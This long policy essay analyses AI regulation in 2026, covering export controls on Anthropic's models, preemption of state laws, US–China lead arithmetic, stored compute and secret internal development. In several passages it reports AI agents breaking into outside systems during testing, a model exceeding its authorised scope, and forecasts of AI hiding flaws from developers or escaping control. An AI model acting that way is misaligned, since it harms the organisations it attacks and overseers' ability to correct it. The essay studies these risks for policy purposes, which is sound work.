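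The procedure had few checks. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet covered foreign nationals from all countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require a review, according to S&P Global (2026). Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but calls the letter "standardless".

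It is less clear that the government singled Anthropic out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) found no explanation for why the order covered only Anthropic's models, and Hegseth publicly celebrated it. But NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI complied with a similar government request to limit GPT-5.6 at first to "a small group of trusted partners". That suggests a wider concern about hacking, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order. Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the earlier measures.

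The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Gokkoyun (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside official testers and a large allocation of computing capacity. Co-founder Tom Brown reportedly replaced chief executive Dario Amodei as its lead negotiator.

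Some of these concessions probably improve safety, since early testing by outsiders can catch flaws before release. Others may mainly have repaired a relationship. The letter set no standard for Fable 5 to meet, so an outsider can't tell which concessions were necessary.

### Removing state laws

Preemption, federal action that displaces state law, is also an intervention because it changes the rules developers face. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump's advisers were to draft a national law overriding conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child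 safety.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress must displace the law, or a court must strike it down. Lawsuits can still have an effect before a final ruling. Colorado replaced its first AI law a month after a court stayed enforcement in a case involving the Justice Department. Legislators already wanted to change the law, though, so the lawsuit was at most part of the cause.

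The case against a patchwork of state rules is serious. A developer usually releases one model for the whole country, so it may have to satisfy the strictest version of each rule, including rules from states where most of its users can't vote. Two states may also require different forms for the same incident. A single federal law would avoid this, and federal officials can use classified information that states lack. For frontier safety, however, the patchwork is still small. California, New York and Illinois impose broadly similar disclosure duties, and most state AI bills concern other things.

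The main danger is that Congress or the courts remove the state laws and nothing replaces them. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI accident is 12 percent with no rules, 10 percent under the state laws and 8 percent under a good federal law. If Congress removes the state laws first and later passes the good law with probability $q$, the expected risk in percent is

$$12(1-q) + 8q = 12 - 4q$$

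If preemption takes effect before the federal duties, the risk is below 10 only if $q$ is greater than one half. If the state laws stay in force until the federal law replaces them, the risk is $10 - 2q$, which is lower than in the first case for any $q$ below 1. Congress can therefore avoid the added risk by making preemption take effect on the same day as the federal duties.

Supporters of preemption can reply that $q$ isn't fixed. Companies may accept a strong federal law only in exchange for relief from state laws, so offering preemption could get the law passed. That is a good argument for including both in one bill, but not for removing the state laws first, because companies would then already have what they wanted. Replacing stronger state laws with a weak federal one would also be a bad exchange, and harder to correct than one state's mistake because it would apply nationwide.

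### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to September reports by the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead federal work on superintelligence as head of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

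The accord could improve on the default if it leads a company to hire an auditor it wouldn't have hired otherwise. It could do harm if legislators treat it as a replacement for state laws that do bind developers.

Companies may also find "voluntary" requests hard to refuse, because the administration making them also awards government contracts and can send export control letters. OpenAI, for example, complied with the GPT-5.6 request but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". A developer can't challenge an informal request in court as easily as an order, and the public may never learn what officials asked for.

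### The same plan without its safeguards

One commenter argues more broadly that this problem affects every plan for restraining AI, however well designed. The argument appears in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States and China to limit AI together. The commenter reasons that for any Plan X that controls the danger from AI without concentrating power, there is a Plan X* that is identical except that it gives more power to whoever carries it out. Because the people in charge would prefer X*, the commenter argues, they will carry it out when the public asks for X.

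The commenter's example is privacy. AI 2040 would let governments monitor nearly all large-scale computing, so that neither country could secretly train a forbidden model. It would also stop companies from keeping records of what people ask in some consumer uses. According to the commenter, this privacy protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip), while up to 100 billion could run without it. The plan has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the deal, but the commenter finds none to enforce the privacy protection, so a government could abandon it and continue monitoring.

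Anthropic had a similar experience domestically in June, on a smaller scale. Days before the Commerce letter, Amodei had proposed that government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Commerce then blocked his company's models without the independent assessment or the protections. His proposal didn't cause the order, but the order shows how officials may use a power to block models when nothing forces them to accept its limits.

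One of AI 2040's authors replies that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how developers train it. He adds that the plan would still work with much stronger privacy rules. Another defence of the plan is that a group of governments that includes real democracies is much less dangerous than a single dictator, even if both have more power than they should.

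These replies are partly fair, because a plan should be compared with what would happen without it. American officials already had the export control and supply chain laws they used against Anthropic, so refusing to pass a new AI law would not have left them powerless. But the replies don't show that the privacy promise would be kept. A promise is safer if the rest of the plan fails without it. For example, if European governments sent their own secrets through a shared AI service, each would insist on checking that nobody was spying, and a government that dropped the checks would lose the service.

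The original argument also overstates its case in saying that leaders would always choose X*, since doing so might lose them an election, a court case or another government's cooperation. The commenter accepts that a well-informed public could insist on Plan X, but doubts that voters will be informed enough or have good enough candidates. The argument is therefore most useful as a warning about particular safeguards that officials could remove unnoticed and with few consequences.

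### Limits on official power

A statute can make those safeguards harder to remove. It might let an agency block a model immediately, but only for 14 days unless independent testers confirm the danger. It might also require the agency to treat every model with comparable abilities the same way. Under that requirement, Commerce would have had to explain in June why Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5 remained available. The statute would also have to be the only legal way to block a model. Otherwise officials who disliked its limits could go back to using export control letters, and the new law would only add to their powers.

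Courts can enforce these limits, but they are slow and often defer to the government on national security. Lin's first order against the Pentagon came 27 days after the February directive, and her final ruling took six months. Commerce withdrew its letter after 18 days, only a week after a company named Legion Legaltech sued over it. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Courts would be more useful if the statute guaranteed a hearing within days and made the government prove the danger.

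Requiring a second agency to agree would work sooner, because it applies before the order goes out. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, found both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 extraordinarily strong. If Lutnick had needed the agreement of an independent body with that expertise, he might have sent a narrower letter or none. The president must not be able to simply overrule or dismiss the second body, or the requirement would only add delay.

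Public reporting is the least burdensome option. An agency could publish each order, its legal basis and a summary of the evidence, and give the secret details to a court and a congressional committee. It might sometimes have to delay publication until the developer had fixed a flaw, so that attackers couldn't learn about it from the report. The law required no such reporting in June, and the public could read the Commerce letter after four days because Bloomberg had obtained a copy.

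## When one country slows down alone

Even a well-drafted law applies only to developers in one government's jurisdiction. If the United States makes its developers slow down, Chinese developers can keep improving their models until they catch up and perhaps overtake them. If one of them then builds a dangerous system first, and takes less care than the American developers would have, the law has increased the risk it was meant to reduce. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* adds that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a weakly enforced one mainly holds back the careful companies.

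Whether this happens depends on how far ahead the regulated country is and how long the delay lasts.

### Lead and delay

Suppose the leading country is $L$ months ahead of the next one and passes a law that delays its own developers by $d$ months. If $d$ is less than $L$, the leader still reaches the dangerous capability first, and its developers have had $d$ extra months to work on safety. If $d$ is greater than $L$, the follower gets there first, and the outcome depends on how careful the follower is.

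Take a lead of seven months, and suppose the leader's system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing delayed it. Each month of delay cuts that by half a percentage point, because the developers use the time for safety work. The follower is less careful, and its system would carry a 20 percent risk. (All the risks are invented.)

With a four-month delay, the leader is still first by three months, and the risk falls to 8 percent. With a ten-month delay, the follower is first by three months, and the risk is 20 percent, twice what it would be without the law. But the ten-month delay would also reduce the risk if the follower were careful enough for its own risk to be 8 percent. If the leader's developers use a four-month delay for something other than safety, they lose more than half their lead without reducing the risk.

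A government never knows its lead exactly. Let $q$ be the chance that a six-month delay loses the lead. The expected risk, in percent, is then

$$7(1-q) + 20q = 7 + 13q$$

which is below 10 only if $q$ is less than about 23 percent. On these figures, the government should impose the delay only if it is at least 77 percent sure of staying ahead. Each further month of delay makes that harder. This is the sound part of David Sacks's remark that "every month counts".

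The model covers only the first dangerous system. With or without the law, a careless follower may build another a few months later, and the leader's care then helps only if the leader uses those months to prepare defences.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put China six to eight months behind the United States. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. DeepSeek's estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

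In July another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking of chatbots. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that America's lead might have collapsed. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that when Kimi K3 was asked to turn known software flaws into working attacks, it gained full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, while the best American systems averaged 20. A country can therefore be almost level in ordinary conversation but far behind in the dangerous capability that a safety law is about, and the lead in that capability is the one that matters in the model.

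Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a 2.7 percent difference from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives about 3 percent. These figures can't go into the model, because two systems may score almost the same on an easy test and still be many months apart. The lag between closed models and open ones, which anyone can download, can't replace a direct measure of the gap between the countries either. Most leading Chinese firms publish their best models, but American firms publish some too, so the lag partly reflects companies' release policies.

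A lead of about seven months is more than long enough to allow delays like the ones companies chose for themselves in 2026, which lasted from days to about two months. A year-long pause would erase that lead unless it also slowed China.

### Whether followers depend on the leader

If the United States slowed down alone, China might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They can train their models on the answers of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already proved, read those companies' published research or steal their secrets. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that reliance on distillation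 may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking.

If each month of American delay costs the follower a fraction $c$ of a month, the leader stays first as long as

$$d < \frac{L}{1-c}$$

With a seven-month lead and $c$ equal to one half, the leader could delay by anything under 14 months and stay ahead, and the ten-month delay that doubled the risk earlier would now reduce it. A 14-month delay would set the follower back seven months, which is roughly all that it gains from following, according to ChinaTalk. A longer delay would not slow the follower any further.

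The effect also depends on whether American companies delay releases or stop training. If they keep developing models but hold each one for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese developers get new models to learn from about six months later, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to last or even widen. If American companies stop training, Chinese developers can catch up with what is already public before they have to make advances on their own. But a release delay does less for safety than stopping training, because the developer still has the dangerous model on its own computers, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

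ChinaTalk also considers limits on inputs such as computing power, and expects these to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, a lead of four doublings. American developers could give up half their computing power and lose only one of those doublings. But this 16-to-one advantage has produced a lead of only about half a year, so compute isn't the only thing that determines who is ahead.

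### Whether companies and researchers would leave

A law might also shorten the lead by driving developers abroad. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, warns that a company that could not tolerate American supervision could relocate, spread its work over several countries or publish its models. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expects the least safety-conscious researchers to join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps by working remotely. Belrose also predicts that illegal laboratories will operate inside the pausing countries and rent computing power elsewhere.

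Neither gives an example of a frontier developer moving to escape a safety law. The best-known threat came in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union over the AI Act. OpenAI still does business there.

Researchers can move more easily than data centres. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing share already stay there to work. A long American pause could persuade some of those who left to return. A company that wanted to leave the United States would have to find land, electricity and advanced chips in its new country, and the American government can refuse to let it export the chips. Lawmakers can further reduce the incentive to leave by applying the law to every company that sells frontier models in the United States, wherever it trains them. A developer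 would then have to give up a huge market to escape the law.

### How rivals would respond

No one has tested whether China would slow down in response to an American slowdown. Koonin expects it wouldn't, because governments keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Belrose thinks other governments would increase their AI spending to get ahead while they could. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is much friendlier to regulation, but it also describes Beijing as endorsing general principles while warning against any framework that might contain China's progress. The evidence that an American delay would slow China by leaving it less to copy is stronger than the evidence that China would choose to slow down.

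The evidence that a follower would be less careful is mixed. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks for its British and American testers, and in one of ten tries it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The public versions of the American models have safeguards, though the testers switched them off for the comparison. But models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, which is a reason not to assume the leader's own risk is very low.

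Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, points out that American AI companies face pressure mostly from other American companies. A company that slows down alone may have a lead of weeks over its closest rival, or none. A national law slows all of its American rivals at the same time, so the lead that matters becomes the country's seven-month lead over China.

### Stored-up compute

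A delay can do harm even if no one overtakes the country that slows down. For example, a law might cap the size of training runs but let companies keep buying chips. When the cap ends, developers can use all the chips they have accumulated at once. Their next models may be far more capable than the last ones, with no intermediate models to learn from.

The sudden jump in capability that could follow the end of a pause is central to Belrose's case against one. The price-performance of the chips used for AI doubled about every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. If that continued during a pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Belrose thinks nearly all the catastrophic risk from AI systems with unintended goals comes from such jumps, because researchers get no chance to find a problem in one model and fix it in the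 next. Ending the pause gradually would help, but Belrose doubts that politicians would manage it, because pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow as other countries caught up.

The effect is much smaller for a short pause. At Belrose's rate, six months of better chips add about 15 percent. Companies also buy more chips every year, and the compute in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, so a six-month pause could roughly double the compute available for the next run. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same amount of compute at about the same date, but in smaller steps. They might buy fewer chips if the law stopped them from training larger models, but they would still need chips to serve customers.

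Belrose's other main objection is that a pause would leave safety researchers stuck with old models. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 supports this objection, because a pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4, in which they could hardly have studied that kind of behaviour. But Belrose also wrote in the same essay that it is hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned (that is, better at doing what people intend), and took this as a hopeful sign for its successors. The break-in is evidence against that optimism.

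### The "dry tinder" criticism of AI 2040

Stored-up compute can also undermine an agreement in which both countries stop together. Under the AI 2040 plan, the United States and China would pause most progress in AI software from about 2030 but let the world's computing power keep growing. The pause is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster with little human involvement.

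In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He compares the extra chips to dry tinder that a city builds huge structures from after halting a fire at its gates. The plan's designers estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about $5^2 = 25$ times faster than without the deal, so a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about $5^4 = 625$ times faster, and the same process would take less than a day.

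How much worse this is depends on the default. If an intelligence explosion would happen anyway and almost certainly end in disaster, speeding it up adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the failed deal could raise that risk greatly.

The plan's answer, according to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is for each country to put nearly all its data centres within the other's reach (American ones in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada), so that either could destroy the other's if the other cheated. Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. American developers might also have copied their best models elsewhere by then. Because a cheater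 could rebuild quickly, China would have to destroy chip factories and robots too, and both countries would lose much of their economies. A government might well hesitate for a few days, which could be long enough for the intelligence explosion to finish.

Davidson's alternative is to limit chips as well. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. This has drawbacks. Improved software is easier to steal than a data centre, and the approach may lead to smaller models that reason in a form people can't read, whereas larger models could be powerful and still reason in plain language. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with the chip limit because it is easier to reverse. Governments can permit more chips later, but they will be very reluctant to destroy valuable existing ones.

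One country can't easily use this remedy alone. If the United States froze its computing power at 16 times China's, and China's doubled every year, the advantage would be gone in four years. A joint deal can also leave the leader worse off if it fails. Under AI 2040, the United States would go from having about ten times China's computing power to less than twice as much, and China would have access to the best algorithms because the plan makes them public. Davidson fears that a country that won the resulting race could rule the world as a dictatorship, but he still thinks the plan reduces the danger from AI itself by more than it increases the danger of dictatorship.

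### National security on both sides

Koonin makes the broadest case against restricting AI development, based on three constraints. Limits are hard to verify because inspectors have no equivalent of uranium to look for. Governments break limits on anything with military value out of self-interest. And beneficial applications, such as better diagnosis and new drugs, create large groups of voters who will oppose restraint. He concludes that regulation that slows the West without equally slowing others is "strategic abdication". He would instead require developers to keep detailed safety records for a government body, strengthen defences against AI attacks, and seek narrow agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons.

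Koonin overstates the verification problem for frontier AI when he says that a credit card and a cloud account are enough. They may be enough to build a capable model, but a frontier model costs more than a credit card can cover. His conclusion about abdication also holds only if the delay is longer than the lead, and he doesn't estimate either. A country with a seven-month lead that slows down by three months is still four months ahead.

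Abiri argues that deregulation for the sake of national security makes a country less secure. He says it would help only if an early lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty development removes. He rejects all three assumptions. Rivals soon get the same capabilities, so a country that drops its safeguards gets a lead of only a few months, while the danger remains. He expects the damage to appear first in cyberattacks and disinformation, then in easier access to biological weapons, and eventually in systems that nobody can control.

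His evidence that leads don't last comes mostly from test scores. The best American model's advantage in a popular chatbot ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But China was about as many months behind in 2026 as it had been on average since 2023. Each capability spreads quickly, but the leader keeps producing new ones, so the lead has been fairly durable.

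Koonin and Abiri therefore disagree mainly about what a country can do with seven months. If it can use them only to sell better chatbots, Abiri is right that they aren't worth much risk. They would be worth far more if the leader could use its AI to speed up its own research and pull further ahead, which the Council on Foreign Relations thinks may already be happening. But a leader in that position could also tolerate a longer delay.

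A government can gain more time for safety work by lengthening its lead. Dickens favours export controls on chips and stronger security against model theft, both of which slow followers without slowing the leader. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that China's lag could grow to nine months, partly because of export controls. But Abiri thinks the controls have pushed Chinese firms to become more efficient, and a reader of Dickens's essay objects that they sour relations with China, whose cooperation a joint slowdown would need. Security against theft doesn't have that drawback, but Dickens concedes that current methods can't stop the most skilled thieves.

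### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies asked for a slowdown that none of them would have to make alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

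The companies committed to the part of the proposal that slows them down the least. Evaluators may delay a release a little, but an American rival can quickly overtake a company that slows its development alone. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work unilaterally that autumn, so the fear of acting alone doesn't prevent every delay.

ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Congress could pass a law making Meta slow down with the other companies, but the United States would need an agreement with Beijing to bind Chinese developers.

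## Secret development inside companies and government

Congress can make Meta or OpenAI slow down only if officials know what those companies are training, and some interventions make that harder to find out. If a law's duties begin when a developer releases a model, the developer can avoid them by keeping its strongest model for its own staff. A government that sees frontier AI as a military asset may also classify the work or take it over, and then hardly anyone outside the project can check it.

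Companies and armies keep secrets without new laws, however, so an intervention is to blame only for the secrecy it adds.

### Rules that apply at release

A duty that begins at release makes sense against misuse by outsiders, since a criminal can't use a model that only the developer's staff can reach. But it does little about what happens inside the company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists dangers that can arise before release. Spies may steal a model's weights, staff may misuse it, or it may escape its developer's control, perhaps even during training. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

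A law that regulates only released models can also lead a developer to keep a model in-house. Suppose releasing a model would bring in $600 million in sales. Serving customers would tie up chips worth $300 million to the developer's own research, and rivals that trained on the model's answers would cost it another $200 million, so the developer would gain $100 million by releasing. If a law required $150 million of tests and reports before release but none before internal use, the developer would lose $50 million by releasing, so it would keep the model in-house. If the law required the same work before internal use, the developer would pay the $150 million either way, so it would release the model.

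These figures are invented. The rule changes the decision only for a developer that was already close to keeping the model in-house. But more developers could end up in that position as models get better at AI research, because the chips that serve customers become more valuable for internal work.

A waiting period before release widens the gap between internal and public models, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), founder Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a new capability's first appearance and its announcement. If that delay is six months and a law adds six months of tests, the developer's staff will be using models a year ahead of the public's. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, the best internal model could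 complete tasks eight times as long as the best public one, instead of about three times as long without the law. Legislators and outside researchers would be judging the danger by the weaker model.

The same delay also keeps the stronger model away from criminals for six more months. The delay makes outcomes worse only if it increases the danger inside the company more than it reduces the danger of misuse.

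Nobody appears to have documented a developer withholding a model to avoid a release rule. The nearest case is the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, but the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so it gave the company little reason to prefer internal use.

### Why companies would hide their best models anyway

Kokotajlo expects secrecy with or without such rules. He predicts that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months while using it to automate its own research, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown. He expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for finding out whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials to decide which warnings to take seriously.

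Kokotajlo worries most about an AI that tries to hide a flaw from its developer. Developers can find and fix most flaws, but a small team in a hurry may well miss one hidden by a system more capable than they are. He thinks the most likely result is an AI that the people in charge believe is safe but that has goals its developers didn't intend. If the AI does obey them, those few people could use it to take over the government, or just to escape punishment for reckless decisions they made during its development.

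He used to think openness was the greater danger because it would intensify the race. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can regardless, and expects China to learn of secret work through spying. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing their funding, but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in this forecast. But if he is right about motives, even the prospect of intervention can increase secrecy. A legislature that spends two years debating a ban gives developers a reason to hide their progress before any law takes effect, so it would do well to pass a reporting requirement first.

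### Two models the public didn't get

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A week later, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from another unreleased model, according to The Next Web. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

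Both were the company's own choices, so neither is evidence of how developers respond to release rules. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra probably protected the public, and a law that punished OpenAI for the gap between its internal and public models would have pushed the company toward releasing it. OpenAI revealed a good deal about the mathematics model's abilities without letting outsiders use it. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but they can't test whether the model would deceive its users or break into other computers.

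### Making internal use visible

The simplest remedy is to make a duty take effect when a developer starts using a model internally, or earlier. Kokotajlo would require a company to publish its best internal test results once its models pass a set score. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model the company uses internally. The company would publish a safety case, a structured argument that its systems aren't endangering anyone, and its employees could criticise it online without asking permission.

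He thinks this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into finding flaws. It would also help competitors. China may learn most of the information by spying anyway, but a smaller American developer might not, and it would learn from public test results which goals are within reach. That could make the race among American companies closer and leave each one less time for safety work. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of this problem but would exclude outside critics.

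Test scores also shouldn't be the only trigger for reporting, since a developer could then avoid reporting by not testing. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that teams in a government project report at fixed intervals, whenever a listed capability appears, and each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set amount. The same triggers would suit companies. In 2025, OpenAI's framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold.

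If a developer ignores the duty, officials will probably have to rely on an employee to tell them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former researcher who said that companies were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Legal protection would help, but its wording matters. A federal law for contractors protects someone who reports "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

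Whistleblowing also depends on how many people know. If each of them has a 2 percent chance of reporting a dangerous model, independently of the others, the chance that somebody does is 98 percent with 200 people, 45 percent with 30 and 10 percent with five. If whistleblower protection doubled each person's chance, the figure would rise to 71 percent with 30 people but only to 18 percent with five. So protection will help less as AI takes over research and fewer employees are involved. One researcher told Harris and Harris that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, might eventually be the only person in the company's innermost group.

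A government could also limit the gap itself. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), suggest requiring the leading developer to offer cheap access to models close to its best. That developer might also have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent rate, a tenfold difference in raw compute takes about 17 months to build up. A tenfold difference in effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, takes somewhat less time. The rule would therefore affect only a developer that had pulled far ahead.

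Such limits spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones, and selling weights gives thieves more places to steal them from. A developer with an unsafe model should be able to close the gap by using the model less instead of releasing it. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one is a mild version of this.

### When the government takes over

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president might be able to create one under the Defense Production Act, the emergency law that officials considered using against Anthropic. The president could direct so many chips to a government project that private frontier training became impossible, even if no company was formally nationalised. It is disputed whether the law would allow this in practice.

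Centralising AI development and classifying it are separate decisions. A single national project could still publish its safety cases, and five separate companies could all do classified work. But a government that merges its developers for military reasons is likely to keep most of the merged project secret.

Kokotajlo thinks that officials will join in the secrecy even if nobody passes a law. A president who learns about a secret project from a whistleblower might shut it down. But if the company has already told the president about the project and asked for help against Chinese spies, the whistleblower looks like a traitor. Company leaders therefore have a strong reason to tell the White House early and tell nobody else. On this account, the default already includes much government secrecy, and a formal takeover would add less secrecy than it seems to.

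Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the market and both make money. A government can protect its security interests through defence contracts with several companies. If they are right, a government that centralises development does so by choice and is responsible for the results.

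### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compare a single Western project, in practice an American one, with several. Merging the companies into one project would reduce the pressure on each to cut corners before a competitor does. The gain may be modest, because teams inside one project can also race each other and regulation could slow several companies at once. Competition also has some benefits, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

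Pooling American chips could lengthen or shorten the lead over China. It might bring the American system forward by three months and extend a seven-month lead to ten. If China then merged its own developers and gained four months, the lead would fall to six months and both countries would reach the dangerous capability sooner. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause near the end.

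A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them with. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than the separate companies had. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal from it and would have an even stronger motive.

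They think the greatest drawback is concentration of power. With no competitor, the project would have little reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would be weaker relative to it. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, such as training an AI to be secretly loyal to one person. The project would also be closely tied to the White House. A company with rivals has to serve its customers to survive, whereas even a well-designed project would rely on checks and balances set by policy, which it could drop if it had enormous power.

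Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", and they warn against confidence in the opposite view. Their conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent and accept that a higher figure could change their minds.

More projects also mean more chances for a fatal mistake. If five developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of making one, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent. A single project with twice the risk of each developer would still be safer, at 10 percent. Real developers use similar methods and would share many of the same mistakes, which narrows the difference. Even so, someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI has a stronger reason to favour centralising development than someone who worries mainly about dictatorship.

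### The case for a government project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including researchers, former spies and special forces soldiers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. In their view, the United States has no real lead until it secures those developers. Beijing may know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does, because China can spy on American companies and American agencies can't lawfully do so.

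Harris and Harris report that a former special forces operator who toured a $2 billion data centre thought an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. Investors have little reason to pay for protection against foreign armies, so Harris and Harris want the government to fund security, control of AI and oversight. Teams studying the problem had told them that existing buildings could not be upgraded to the level of security required.

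Readers can't check much of this, because most of the sources are anonymous and the published version blacks out many details. The evidence is also stronger for securing AI companies than for merging them. Harris and Harris say that most of the energy and security experts they consulted, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day. They propose a partnership in which companies build the AI and the government supervises it. Hadshar and Davidson would reply that the government can provide or require the same protection at several companies. Neither side settles whether it could do so fast enough, which is a question for security engineers.

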